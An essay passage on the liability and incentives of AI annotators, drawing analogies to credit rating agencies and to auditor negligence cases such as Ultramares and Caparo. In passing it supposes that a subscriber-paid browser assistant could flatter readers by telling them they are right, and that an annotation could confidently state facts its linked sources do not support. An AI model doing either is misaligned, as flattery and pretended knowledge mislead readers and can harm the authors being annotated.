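Later defaults can help distinguish the two, because borrowers with unfairly low ratings should default less often than expected for their ratings. Bannier and colleagues, whom Gibert cites, studied banks outside the United States that Standard & Poor's rated between 1996 and 2006. The banks with unsolicited ratings defaulted less often, which the researchers took as evidence that the agency had acted strategically.

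Charging authors is risky because a deployer that sold them a prominent reply or a quicker review would have a reason to treat those who didn't buy worse. X creates a similar incentive by reserving Grok's replies for subscribers at busy times, though nothing suggests that it makes Grok harsher to sell subscriptions.

Charging readers instead doesn't guarantee accuracy. Fazeli (2020) studied Egan-Jones, a rating agency that investors pay, and found that it tended to upgrade higher-yield bonds. Regulations require some investors to hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so a generous rating makes a risky, high-yield bond cheaper for them to own. The agency seems to have given its customers the ratings they wanted. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) also reports that investors' preferences are likely to bias such ratings, although scrutiny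 by a company's investors can counteract this. A browser assistant with paying subscribers could have the same fault, since many readers prefer to be told they are right.

Annotations differ from credit ratings in two ways. A rating is a forecast, and a record of defaults eventually shows how good an agency's forecasts are, but nobody keeps a similar record for most annotations. A borrower can also request a rating and show the agency its private accounts, whereas few authors can commission a better annotation. Authors are therefore in a weaker position than borrowers, and annotators have less to fear from being wrong.

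### Auditors and the strangers who rely on them

Auditors check a company's accounts for the company, but lenders and investors rely on the results. In 1924 the accountants Touche, Niven certified that Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, had a net worth of about $1.07 million, when it was insolvent. An employee had added about $707,000 of fictitious sales to the books, and the auditors missed them. They had given the company 32 numbered copies of the balance sheet, knowing that it would show them to lenders but not which ones. Ultramares, a finance company, saw one, lent Stern money and lost it. A jury awarded Ultramares $187,576 for the auditors' negligence.

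New York's highest court rejected that award. Cardozo (1931), in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, agreed that the audit could be called careless but held that the auditors did not owe lenders a duty of care, because one slip could then expose them to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". They did owe lenders honesty, and Cardozo counted "the pretense of knowledge when knowledge there is none" as fraud. That phrase would also describe an annotation that confidently states a date and links to pages that don't mention it, although fraud would be difficult to prove against the company behind the software.

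Cardozo contrasted the case with an earlier one about a sale of beans. The seller had asked public weighers to certify the weight and give the buyer a copy, and their mistake made the buyer pay too much. Those weighers did owe the buyer care, because the whole purpose of the certificate was to inform the buyer.

English law draws a similar line. In the House of Lords case *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), Caparo had taken over Fidelity, a maker of electrical equipment, after reading its audited accounts, which showed a profit of about £1.3 million. Caparo alleged that Fidelity had really lost more than £400,000, and sued the auditors. It lost the case. In the leading speech, Lord Bridge explained that the auditors would have had to know that their statement would reach Caparo, or an identifiable group that included it, in connection with a particular kind of transaction, and that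 Caparo was very likely to rely on it. He distinguished this from a statement in general circulation.

*Liability of auditors* (Huntley and Mirchandani, 1996) cites a 1995 High Court decision, *ADT v BDO Binder Hamlyn*, as proof that *Caparo* will not always protect auditors from outsiders' claims. Lord Bridge himself discussed a case in which a surveyor hired by a mortgage lender to value a house owed a duty of care to the buyer, who had paid the fee and relied on the valuation. So a professional can work for one person and owe a duty of care to another who has no right to instruct them.

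These cases suggest that a deployer owes more to some readers than to others. If someone asks a browser assistant whether an article's advice about a medicine is safe to follow, the answer has one known reader and an obvious purpose, like the bean weighers' certificate. A public note that thousands of strangers may use for any purpose is more like Stern's balance sheet. But the cases mostly concern people who lost money, and courts have not yet said how far the reasoning applies to chatbots.

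One reason for protecting auditors hardly applies to annotators. *Economic Harm*, a reading hosted by Harvard, quotes a Massachusetts court that also refused to make auditors liable to everyone who might foreseeably rely on their reports. The court noted that the client controls who sees a report once the auditor hands it over. A newspaper or platform that runs an annotator decides where the annotations appear and often knows how many people have read them.

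The analogy fits authors least well. A company normally hires its auditor and opens its books to them, while the outsiders in these cases lost money because they chose to rely on what the auditor wrote. An author has neither hired the AI nor relied on its annotation, and is harmed because other people believe it. But this difference also removes Cardozo's main worry, that a duty of care to every possible reader might have no clear limit. A duty to the author is owed to one person, who is usually named in the work.
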